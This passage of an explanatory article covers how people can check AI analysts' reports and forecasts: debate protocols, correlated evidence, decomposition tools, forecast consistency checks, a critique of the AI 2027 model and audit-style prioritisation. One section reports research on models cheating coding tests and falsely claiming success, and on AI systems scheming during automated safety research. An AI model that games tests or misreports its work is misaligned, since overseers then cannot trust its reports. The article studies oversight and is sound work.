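2. Alice splits the claim into smaller claims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
3. Alice picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They split that claim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

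Alice earns points when Bob's estimates are inconsistent, or the person judges them wrong, in the direction she predicted. She earns more points for larger errors.

Suppose again that one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points and she earns little. If she hides the flaw among ten more claims at the next level, he is off by about one percentage point. His estimates still imply that one of the ten claims is false, so he can reject the conclusion. In the hospital example, Bob could likewise reject the total without saying which line is wrong.

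Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can compete successfully with Alice, on average, using not much more computation than she does, as long as each step has only a few parts. Their upper limit on his computation grows with *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts. Going from two parts to ten raises the limit by a factor of about 84 million.

An honest Alice is sure to win only under two further conditions. She must know the right answer to every smaller claim, and the argument must be stable. Suppose each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is stable with constant ρ if

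probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

The lower ρ is, the more stable the argument. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and an argument concludes that most do. That conclusion would change if a quarter of the favourable studies were wrong. If a random quarter of them is always wrong, each has a 25% chance of error and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has a ρ of 10, because each step could have a 10% chance of error and one of them could always fail. A conclusion that depends on a single assumption has a ρ of 1. The method may therefore reject arguments with many indispensable steps even when they are right.

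Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that this caution is justified because the method can't distinguish correct arguments of this kind from false ones. They suggest leaving mathematical steps, which often need such precision, to proof-checking software. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects the original main theorem, which defined stability wrongly.

The office-tool estimate fails the other condition, since nobody knows what share of the saved time the 6,000 people will put to use next year. Also, the guarantee is that AI systems trained with these rewards learn to answer correctly in most cases, so the verdict on any one report could still be wrong. The evidence for this guarantee is a proof rather than an experiment with people or language models.

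### Evidence that shares a premise

Debate works best when a conclusion follows from a series of steps, but many conclusions depend on a collection of studies, none of them decisive. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that current methods of splitting up work don't handle such conclusions well. Its four authors wrote it at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, helped devise both debate and its prover-estimator version.

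Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan to have AI systems do most of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. The research would estimate the probability that the next system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the AI systems doing the research were scheming. Much of the work consists of judgements that have no clear test and that people tend to get wrong, such as how much a laboratory result reveals about behaviour in real use, and how to combine many uncertain results into one probability.

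People also make errors in such judgements, but the paper gives five reasons why errors in AI research would be harder to spot. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model being tested. Copies of one model share training data and weights, so they are more likely to be wrong together. AI systems can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry and can't see which results depend on one another. Finally, future systems may use arguments that people can't follow at all.

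The evidence for these reasons is uneven. The first has experimental support: Wen and colleagues found that training on approval made wrong answers more convincing. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, and they don't measure whether AI research contains more undetected errors than human research.

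Their argument is also weaker for ordinary estimates, because later events often expose a mistake. An organisation that buys a useless office tool can find out within a year and cancel the contract, but one that wrongly declares a powerful AI system safe may not get a second chance. Bowkis and colleagues therefore want AI systems to make these safety judgements reliably the first time. They see two ways to train for this. One is to train the systems on similar tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over, but it is hard to tell whether it has. The other is scalable oversight.

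They have two objections to existing forms of scalable oversight. The first is that some parts will still need judgement. In the office-tool tree, for example, someone has to decide how far the results of a trial among volunteers apply to other staff, and experts may disagree. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of difficult research. The second, more serious objection is that existing methods "do not satisfactorily deal with correlated uncertainty" when they combine the parts.

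Suppose three departments each test the office tool and conclude that it pays for itself, and each study has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³, or 0.1%. But suppose all three stopped timing when the draft appeared, and this has a 5% chance of making all their conclusions wrong. Even if each study's overall chance of error is still 10%, the chance that all three are wrong is now about 5%, or fifty times what it was with independent errors. Adding seven more studies that stop timing at the same point would leave that chance at about 5%, while for ten independent studies it would be one in ten billion.

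A reviewer who checked the studies one by one could miss this, because each has the same 10% chance of error either way. Making the shared premise a separate question helps. If the reviewer can confirm that stopping the clock at the draft does no harm, the chance that all three studies are wrong falls to about 0.015%.

Prover-estimator debate deals with part of the problem. Bob gives probabilities for combinations of answers, so he can express that three claims are probably either all true or all false. But an honest Alice still has to know whether each claim is true, which is rarely possible when the evidence is uncertain.

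Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an AI system picked out the few most important studies to simplify the task, the reviewer would have to trust its choice. They suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and engineering safety, such as diagrams that record which pieces of evidence depend on which. They also propose testing AI systems on sets of related events to see whether they combine the probabilities correctly.

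### Do people find more errors?

Several teams have built tools that split an AI analyst's work into visible steps. Users of these tools often feel more confident, but there is less evidence that they find more errors.

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of an AI data analyst. The first was an ordinary chat. The second worked step by step and showed its assumptions and code at each step. The third listed all its assumptions, then its plan, then its code. Users could edit the assumptions in the second and third versions. Each of the eighteen participants completed two tasks with every version, and each task contained two problems that the AI would get wrong without help. For example, when asked to find the best-rated products by Nivea, the AI missed the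 company's sub-brands.

Participants felt more in control with the two versions that split up the work, and said checking was easier. One said that editable assumptions made them more critical, whereas in the chat they would "just go with it". But in 31 of the 108 attempts, people declared a task finished while a problem remained. This happened 13 times with the chat, 10 times with the full list of assumptions and 8 times with the step-by-step version. These differences could easily be due to chance. The study was small and used models that are now out of date, so it can't rule out a real benefit.

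The full list helped one participant notice that some television dramas had "Unknown" as their genre, because the tool showed a summary of the data beside each assumption. But people found the version with the full list more overwhelming than the chat. A list of assumptions is probably more useful if it is short and shows the relevant data.

*MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a better display can improve the work. The tool divides the record of an AI analyst's run into stages, and users can read each stage as a one-line title, as full code or at levels of detail in between. It also warns about suspicious steps and suggests fixes. Fifteen people each built two prediction models with one of three tools.

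| | Raw record | Summaries and warnings | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models built correctly | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time per model | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Warnings fixed per person | No warnings shown | 0.8 | 2.8 |

People using MUSE or the summaries built correct models more often than people using the raw record, though each group had only five people. MUSE users were the most confident in their results and trusted them more than summary users did, but they didn't build correct models more often than summary users. They did fix more of the flagged problems, which may have improved their models in ways that a pass-or-fail score doesn't show.

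More than half of the warnings were about unverified assumptions about the data, such as what a column meant. Yet users requested revisions after only two warnings about the meaning of the data or the subject matter, and asked a question about one. They requested seven revisions after warnings about testing a model on a single split of the data, a problem with a standard fix. Chen and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to act on a warning that comes with a clear fix. A warning about an assumption may therefore need to include a concrete next step, such as whom to ask what a column means.

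*AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a display for longer analyses in which an AI analyst follows several lines of inquiry at once. The display arranges the findings along a timeline and traces each column of data through the findings that use it. Twelve students rated its usability at an average of 87 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire, and several said that seeing the steps increased their trust or sense of control. But the study had no comparison group and did not count errors, so it can't show whether that trust was justified.

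One of its case studies shows how a person supervising an analysis can introduce an assumption. A data analyst wanted to know what was related to an unexplained popularity score in a Twitter dataset. AdaLens proposed one analysis of the numerical columns and another of the categories and yes-or-no columns. The analyst stopped the second before it produced any results, because he wanted to look at the numbers first, and later asked for a final report. Unless that report mentions the cancelled analysis, a reader may assume that the categories and yes-or-no columns are unrelated to the score.

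AdaLens can show that two findings use the same column, but not that they share an assumption. Liu and colleagues suggest adding this in future. It would help with the problem Bowkis and colleagues raise, since a reviewer could see that three favourable studies all stopped measuring at the same point.

### Partial checks can still help

Splitting up an analysis is useful if it makes each check less work, even if it doesn't expose every error. For much AI work, a person could judge any one part given enough time, but there are too many parts to judge them all.

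Suppose a report contains 200 claims and a full check of each takes two hours. A reviewer can check 20 of them in a 40-hour week. If full checks catch 90% of faults and the faults are spread evenly, the reviewer finds 9% of the faults in the report. Now suppose a debate or a well-drawn tree reduces each claim to a question the reviewer can answer in ten minutes, and this quick check catches only 60% of faults. The reviewer can then check all 200 claims in about 33 hours and find 60% of the faults. These figures are invented, but the quick checks would still find more faults than the week of full checks even if they caught only 10%.

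The advantage applies only to faults inside the claims. Neither kind of check would reveal a cost missing from the report, so the reviewer could use the seven hours left over to examine how the claims fit together and look for premises they share. The reviewer also needs to know roughly how much the quick check misses, because someone who treated a clean result as proof would act on the report while 40% of its faults remained.

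## How can a forecast be checked before its outcome is known?

A reviewer can check most claims in a report against existing records, but a forecast's main claim has no such record until the outcome is known. By then, the decision it was meant to inform may be long past.

Even the outcome reveals little about a single forecast. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been sound, because events with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. Researchers therefore score forecasters over many questions, often with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

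Two forecasts can also give the same probability for different reasons. Suppose two AI analysts both estimate a 70% chance that the office tool will pay for itself in its first year. One relies on the stopwatch trial and the other on the accounts of a similar organisation that already uses the tool. If timing in the trial stopped when the draft appeared, the first forecast loses its support but the second doesn't. Someone who saw only the matching numbers might think the forecasts confirmed each other.

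### Probabilities that contradict each other

A reviewer can test whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other before the outcome is known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes ten such checks. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%, the probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one, and two wordings of the same question must get the same probability.

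Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 60% chance that the office tool will pay for itself next year and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. A bettor who trusts both figures would pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the tool pays for itself, and 50 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.10 together and exactly one of them wins, so the bettor loses 10 cents whatever happens.

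The same bettor loses money if a joint event has too high a probability. If the forecaster gives a 40% chance that the tool pays for itself and the organisation renews the contract, but only a 30% chance that the organisation renews, the bettor buys a ticket on the joint event for 40 cents and sells one on the renewal for 30 cents. The bettor is then down 10 cents and can't win it back, because the first ticket pays $1 only if the organisation renews, and in that case the bettor owes $1 on the second. If the organisation renews a tool that did not pay for itself, the bettor owes the $1 but collects nothing, and the loss is $1.10.

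Paleka and colleagues use a guaranteed loss of this kind to score all ten checks. In their version the prices move as the bettor trades, so the amounts are smaller. If the forecaster gives probability *p* to an event and *q* to its negation, the score is

−2 × ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

Probabilities of 60% and 50% score about 0.01, the level at which the researchers count a check as failed. The sum of 89% and 1% is also ten points away from 100%, but that pair scores more than five times as high because small differences matter more near 0% or 100%.

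By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from prediction markets and 52% of those on questions based on news articles. It also failed more than half of the paraphrase checks, so rewording a question often changed its forecast. All the models in that study date from 2024.

Newer models still give inconsistent answers to related questions asked separately. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search. The model's probabilities for an event and its negation should add up to 100%, but the sum was typically off by about 22 percentage points.

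Models look far more consistent if they answer related questions together. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that takes its questions from a prediction market and asks for the probabilities of all an event's possible outcomes at once. Nearly all the 2025 models tested gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up correctly, though they also saw the market's prices, which probably helped. A reviewer checking consistency should therefore ask each question in a new conversation, because a model that sees both questions can make the answers match.

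### Repairing a contradiction

A contradiction between forecasts shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a candidate forecast to have a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Setting both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction, but if the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, it also makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right.

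In one experiment, a method that used a language model without extra training removed every contradiction the researchers measured but made the Brier score 4% worse. Paleka and colleagues similarly found that adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to pass particular checks did not reliably improve their accuracy or their performance on other checks.

Yuan and colleagues had more success when they trained a small model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. This reduced contradictions by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. A reviewer can do something similar by asking for the reasons behind two conflicting forecasts and looking for a fact or premise that only one of them uses.

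Accuracy and consistency can also improve together without any such repair. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts reduced contradictions even though the training did not target them.

### What consistency checks miss

Passing some checks is better evidence of skill than passing others. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks, including the one on negation. Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, those with more consistent conditional probabilities tended to have better Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on news questions. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which may explain part of these correlations.

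A consistent set of forecasts can also rest on a false assumption. Suppose an AI analyst assumes that nobody spends time checking the office tool's output. It gives a 90% chance that the tool pays for itself, a 10% chance that it doesn't, and an 80% chance of a surplus above $10 million. These figures are consistent with each other. Forecasts from a simulation are automatically consistent, because each probability is the share of runs in which the event happens. This is true even if every run leaves out checking time.

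One of the ten checks can help if the reviewer already suspects a missing factor. For any event A and any condition B,

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B),

where P(A | B) is the probability of A if B is true. Let A be that the tool pays for itself, and B that staff spend more than six minutes checking each task. Asked about these separately, the analyst might give B a 50% chance, and A a 10% chance if B is true and a 95% chance if it isn't. Together these imply a 52.5% chance that the tool pays for itself, far below the original 90%. The gap suggests that the first forecast ignored checking time, but the reviewer had to think of checking time to ask the question.

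### Grading the reasons

A reviewer can't detect a shared false premise from the probabilities, so they also have to read the reasoning. Yang, Mahns and colleagues tried to automate this by having Claude Sonnet 4 grade the written reasoning behind forecasts on five points, each scored from 1 to 5: the choice of sources, the evidence taken from them, how well the reasoning combined that evidence, whether the probability followed from the reasoning, and how the reasoning dealt with uncertainty.

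The stronger models got similar grades for finding and extracting evidence but different grades for combining it. GPT-5 scored 4.14 for combining evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.19 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 2.93. Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the five main models, scored 2.29. These are all 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

People graded 170 of the same pieces of reasoning without seeing the AI's grades. Their grades differed from the AI's by about 0.4 points on average, and over 94% were within one point. That agreement is probably good enough to compare models over many forecasts, but a half-point difference between two individual forecasts means little.

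The grades also only partly matched accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly higher average grade than Grok 4 but a slightly worse Brier score, though the difference in Brier scores could be chance. Asking models to set out their reasoning more fully barely changed their accuracy, so the written reasoning may be more of a summary than a record of how the model reached its number. A reader can look through it for premises that would make the forecast wrong, but can't assume it lists them all.

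### Stated uncertainty, prompts and news coverage

A forecaster's stated uncertainty could help show where the doubtful assumptions are, if it is reliable. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested how far it can be trusted. The researchers asked models to estimate 178 statistics, such as the average funding of a certain type of company, and to give each answer as a probability distribution. The statistics came from existing datasets on jobs, company finance and health, so the researchers knew the answers, but few of the figures were likely to have been published.

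Most models were no more accurate on average than an estimate based on five random records from the data. On company finance, even the best models' ranges had to extend three standard deviations either side of the central estimate to capture 80% of the true values, when about 1.3 would have been enough if their stated uncertainty had been right. On salaries, however, their ranges tended to be too wide. A model's confidence did not reliably indicate its accuracy, and changing the prompt or the settings made little difference.

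The models are all now old (GPT-4-class systems, o3-mini, o4-mini, Qwen3-235B and two versions of Llama 3.1), and none of the questions was about the future. The results still agree with those of Epstein and colleagues, whose models gave ranges that were too narrow. A reviewer who checked only the forecasts with the widest ranges could easily miss the worst assumptions.

Telling a model how to reason doesn't seem to reliably improve its forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request on 100 questions, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Asking the model to split the question into component events or to carry out a premortem made no significant difference to accuracy. Asking it to start from how often similar events had happened helped slightly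 in one analysis but not in the main one.

A prompt to use Bayesian reasoning, which means updating a starting probability as evidence comes in, made forecasts worse by 0.03 on the Brier score. It also produced the most extreme forecasts, on average 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request, apparently without adding any knowledge to support them. A second experiment added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and combined several prompts, and again no prompt reliably improved accuracy. Splitting a forecast into parts may still help a reviewer check it, but doesn't necessarily make the forecast better.

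The amount of news a model reads can also affect its forecast. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), mean forecasts from small models built on Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-8B rose from 20% on questions with no retrieved articles to 46% on questions with three to five, although only 15% of the events happened. Questions that attract more coverage may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the articles caused the rise. But adding five balanced articles to each question still raised forecasts by 3 to 7 percentage points. Most of the study concerns fabricated articles, which moved the forecasts much further.

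These forecasters seem to treat the amount of coverage as evidence that an event will happen, though larger models may not. A reviewer can check for this by counting a forecast's independent sources, since ten articles based on one press release provide only one source's evidence. In Lu and Zhang's tests, having the model make a separate forecast from each article and taking the median improved one forecaster's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222.

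### The AI 2027 growth curve

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes superintelligent AI arriving in 2027. The group presented 2027 as a plausible date rather than its median estimate. The scenario came with a forecasting model, written by people, of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Soon afterwards, a computational physicist who writes as titotal read the model's code and challenged its structural assumptions, which are those about its form rather than the values of its inputs.

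The simpler version of the model used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI can complete at a given success rate. This version used the horizon for 80% success, estimated at 15 minutes, and forecast when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder. One forecaster set that threshold at six weeks of work and another, Eli Lifland, set it at ten years.

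Each gave a probability of about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, in which the horizon doubles in 4.5 months and every later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The write-up described this in words. When titotal turned it into an equation, the time needed for *n* doublings came to

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months.

This never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* becomes, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon within four years from any starting point. The table below applies the formula to a threshold of 250 working hours, or about six weeks.

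| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 206 months | 45 months |

With the superexponential curve, starting from a level 60 billion times lower delays the result by only 16 months. A Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond start in the full simulation. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

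The critic titotal accepted that a curve that goes to infinity can still be a reasonable approximation over a short period, but objected that the forecasters had given little reason to choose this one. The forecasters argued that moving from one-month to two-month tasks probably takes fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks, and that recent progress had been faster than the long-run trend. But recent progress would also fit a one-off switch to a faster, steady rate. The original model also gave no range for the 10% figure, even though that figure had a large effect on the result.

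To test the choice of curve, titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. The curves matched the data about equally well, but one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Varying the inputs of either curve alone would not have revealed this difference.

The model also included the assumption that AI would speed up AI research. This applied to every curve, so even the one labelled "exponential" grew faster than exponentially. Titotal ran the speed-up formula backwards and found that it put the pace of research at about 0.6 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025. That increase is much larger than the 3–30% by which one of the forecasters thought AI tools had sped up progress.

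### Conceded and disputed

The forecasters preferred a second, more complicated version of the model. It first estimated when AI would score 1.5, their figure for the best human, on a set of research tasks called RE-Bench. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, assumed that scores would level off at 2.0, and reported that any ceiling between 1.75 and 2.25 gave much the same answer. Every ceiling in that range is above 1.5, so the test did not cover the possibility that AI would level off below the best human. With a ceiling of 1.4, for example, the predicted score would never reach 1.5.

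The code used dates the forecasters had entered themselves, not the fitted curve, though Lifland said the curve had informed those dates. He agreed to make this clear. At first titotal called the write-up false on this point. After finding the dates in one of its tables, titotal withdrew the charge but still thought the write-up was misleading.

Lifland also conceded that a widely shared graph did not represent the model. People involved in the project had used the graph, which showed a smooth curve through METR's data, to judge whether new AI systems were on track. But the curve did not come from running the model, so a new result close to it was not evidence that the model was right. Lifland also agreed to drop one argument for superexponential growth, which was that the shrinking delay between finishing an AI model and releasing it supported the forecast's curve. titotal showed that the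 shrinking delay would instead make recent progress look faster than it was.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. But they rejected titotal's main conclusion, and still held that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that no better forecast existed. Lifland first said the criticism would not change their median date significantly, then added that the revisions it led to might do so.

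Part of the disagreement was about what a critic has to provide. The authors asked which model people should use instead, and some readers replied that a poor model can be worse than none. A reviewer can show that a result depends on an unsupported choice without offering a replacement model, but this doesn't establish that the forecast is wrong or whether the true date is earlier or later. To illustrate this, titotal drew six growth curves, which gave dates ranging from 2026 to never.

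Lifland had published a revised model in June 2025, shortly before titotal's criticism appeared. It gave the 10% figure a range, and the median date in his preferred version moved about two years later, to 2030. But the disputed type of curve became more prominent, with a probability of about 90% that growth would become superexponential at some point, though often later than in the original. The new model also kept the original formula for research speed-ups but fed the result through a more complicated set of equations. When titotal reviewed it, most of these equations had no published explanation, and Lifland had not compared the model with past data.

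## What should a reviewer with one hour check first?

Few reviewers can fit new growth curves to a forecast's data, as titotal did. A reviewer with only an hour has to choose which figures to check.

Checking claims at random is better for learning whether a report has errors throughout than for finding a single decisive error. Suppose a report makes 50 claims, one of them contains an error that reverses the conclusion, and each check takes six minutes. In an hour, the reviewer can check ten claims and has a 20% chance of reaching the decisive one. A 90% chance would take 45 checks, or four and a half hours. If five of the 50 claims are wrong, ten random checks have a 69% chance of finding at least one of them.

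Choosing the ten claims by judgement is better than choosing them at random if it has more than a 20% chance of including the decisive error, which is a low threshold. But neither method will find an assumption that the report never states, because it isn't one of the 50 claims.

### What an answer is worth

Health economists have a method for deciding which unknowns deserve research, and it also works for deciding what to check. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, explain how to calculate the expected value of perfect information, which is the average gain from learning the truth before making a decision. For a single input *x*, it is

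E[best expected net benefit once *x* is known] − best expected net benefit now,

where E is the average over the possible values of *x*, and "best" means that the decision-maker picks whichever option looks better at that point. Information has value only if it might change the decision.

In the office-tool example, suppose that the useful share of saved time is equally likely to be 100%, 70% or 40%. After paying $30 million for the tool, the organisation would gain $25.2 million, gain $8.64 million or lose $7.92 million, respectively. The average is a gain of $8.64 million, so it should buy the tool if it can't learn more. If it could learn the share first, it would still buy at 100% or 70%, but not at 40%. Learning the share is therefore worth $2.64 million, because it gives the organisation a one-in-three chance of avoiding a $7.92 million loss.

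The table repeats the calculation for two of the report's stated inputs, with the useful share at its average of 70%.

| Input | Equally likely values | Gain or loss (millions) | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved time that is useful | 100%, 70%, 40% | $25.2, $8.64, −$7.92 | $2.64 million |
| Minutes saved per task | 15, 12, 9 | $18.3, $8.64, −$1.02 | $0.34 million |
| Staff who use the tool | 70%, 60%, 50% | $15.1, $8.64, $2.2 | Nothing |

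The share of staff who use the tool adds to the spread of results, but the organisation should buy the tool at all three values of that share, so learning the true value would not help it decide.

These values can't simply be added together. Learning both the useful share and the minutes would be worth $2.75 million, so once the reviewer knows the useful share, learning the minutes adds only $0.11 million. The reviewer should therefore reconsider the order of the remaining checks after each answer.

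The values also depend on guessed probabilities. If the reviewer gave the 40% case only a 5% chance and split the rest equally between the other two cases, learning the useful share would be worth about $0.4 million and learning the minutes would be worth nothing, so the useful share would still come first.

The $2.64 million is an upper limit, because no one-hour check will reveal exactly how 6,000 people will use their time next year. Jackson and colleagues also describe how to value an imperfect study. For example, a staff survey might give a warning 80% of the time if the true share is 40%, and 10% of the time if it is higher. The organisation would do better not to buy after a warning, so the survey would be worth about $0.98 million, far more than most surveys cost. The best use of the hour may therefore be to show that the organisation should run a survey before it signs the contract.

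Collecting more of the same evidence may help little. Jackson and colleagues' example, a model of air pollution and strokes, includes a term for how far a figure measured elsewhere might differ from the local one. As that possible difference grows, a local measurement becomes more useful and further data from elsewhere becomes less useful. By the same reasoning, the organisation could learn more from timing twenty ordinary employees than from timing another 200 volunteers.

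### Naming the factor first

Like a sensitivity analysis, the calculation works only on uncertainties that someone has written into the model, and it needs probabilities for each one. *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* likewise warns that the total covers only the uncertainty the analyst has described.

The original office-tool report counts all saved time as useful. Under that assumption, no stated input can reverse the decision on its own within its range, so learning the true value of any one of them is worth nothing. If each of the three inputs has three equally likely values, only one of the 27 combinations loses money. It loses $4.1 million, so learning all three values is worth only about $0.15 million. An AI analyst that ran this calculation on its own inputs would report, correctly for its model, that almost nothing was worth checking.

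### How people check now

For *Vibe Analysis* (2026), Spivak, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 18 people who make data visualisations about how they use language models and check the results. Eight looked for visible errors, a check one of them called the "sniff test". Five spot-checked a few data points, and five compared summary statistics, such as the minimum and maximum, with the source data. Four ran the code, three went back to the raw data, three asked a model to do the checking, and two read the code.

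Several of these checks can expose an obvious error. But one participant said the most common problem was code that ran but gave slightly wrong results, for example because it grouped the data incorrectly, and that these results usually looked fine at first glance. None of the listed checks involves asking what the analysis leaves out. Spivak and colleagues warn that their counts don't show how common each habit is among practitioners in general, and participants may have had habits they didn't mention.

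Beginners seem to check far less. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of novices who made charts with conversational AI, reports only three attempts to verify data in 60 sessions. It adds that a second chart or a summary figure is a real check only if it doesn't reuse the first chart's intermediate results.

People also tend to check what they know how to check. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) describes an earlier study of 22 analysts, in which those comfortable with code read it and others relied on written explanations or returned to the original data. So a reviewer who is good at spreadsheets may spend the whole hour on formulas, even when the decision depends on an assumption about how people spend their afternoons. Relying on explanations is risky because, in another experiment the paper cites, they made people more likely to accept an AI recommendation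 whether or not it was right.

### Rules from auditing and banking

Financial auditors can't check every transaction either, so they use materiality to decide what matters. Weaver's *What Makes an Audit Issue “Material”?* explains that the US standard on materiality takes its test from a Supreme Court decision. Under that test, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely see it as significantly changing the overall picture. The definition of a load-bearing assumption is similar, but it concerns one particular decision rather than a reader's judgement.

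The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, applies this idea in its standard *AS 2315*. Auditors set a tolerable misstatement, the largest error they can accept in an account. They individually examine any item that is too risky to leave to sampling, such as one that could exceed that limit on its own, and may sample the rest. In the office-tool report, overstating the tool's value by more than $25.2 million reverses the recommendation, so any assumption that could cause an error that large needs its own check. Smaller errors can add up, so the limit for individual checks should be below $25.2 million.

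The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 11* notes that even smaller misstatements can matter because of their circumstances, such as a conflict of interest. A reviewer might therefore check a modest figure early if it came from the company selling the tool.

AS 2315 also covers omissions. An auditor can't find an unrecorded purchase by sampling recorded ones, so the auditor has to sample from a source that would include it, such as later payments. For unrecorded sales, the source might be shipping documents. Similarly, the office-tool report leaves out the time people spend checking the tool's drafts, but this would show up if the reviewer watched someone use the tool or looked at how much people edit the drafts.

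Under the PCAOB's *AS 2501*, auditors reviewing an estimate should identify its significant assumptions and judge them both individually and in combination. These usually include assumptions that the estimate is sensitive to, that are open to bias, that rest on unobservable data, or that depend on what the company intends and is able to do. The assumption about the useful share of saved time fits this description well. But auditors pick from the assumptions the company used, so they would first have to notice that this was one of them.

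Professionals who have these rules still resort to easier checks. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025) lists common failings at firms that audit smaller companies. Some auditors did not identify the significant assumptions, and some only asked questions or redid the arithmetic. The list doesn't give the number of firms.

Bank regulators apply materiality to whole models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. It bases a model's materiality on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much of the bank's business its output affects. Highly material models warrant rigorous review, while a bank may do little more with an immaterial one than list it and watch for changes. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" by people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to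 be objective, and enough influence to get it changed.

Bank guidance helps an organisation decide which of its reports deserve an hour of review, while audit standards help the reviewer decide which parts of a report to spend that hour on.

Neither was written for AI analysts. The bank guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. It also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, such as the office-tool estimate. The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

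### One hour, in order

The procedure below combines these rules with the results of the experiments on reviewers. No one has tested it in a trial, and the timings are guesses. Before starting, the reviewer gives an AI reviewer the report and its run record, because AI reviewers do much better with the record. The AI can check the arithmetic, the sources and whether the report matches the record while the person does something else.

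1. Minutes 0 to 10: read only the question and the recommendation, then list what a good answer would have to include. For the office tool, the list might cover licences, training, the time people spend writing requests and correcting drafts, and what they do with the time left over. PCAOB staff warn that auditors can anchor on the company's own estimate, and AS 2501 lets them build an independent one for comparison. Writing the list before reading the analysis applies the same idea on a small scale.

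2. Minutes 10 to 20: find the break-even point. For the office tool, that is 54% of the saved time. At a price of $5 million it would be 9%, and the reviewer could reasonably stop here and give the other 40 minutes to another report. This step rests on arithmetic and on the bank regulators' principle of matching effort to materiality.

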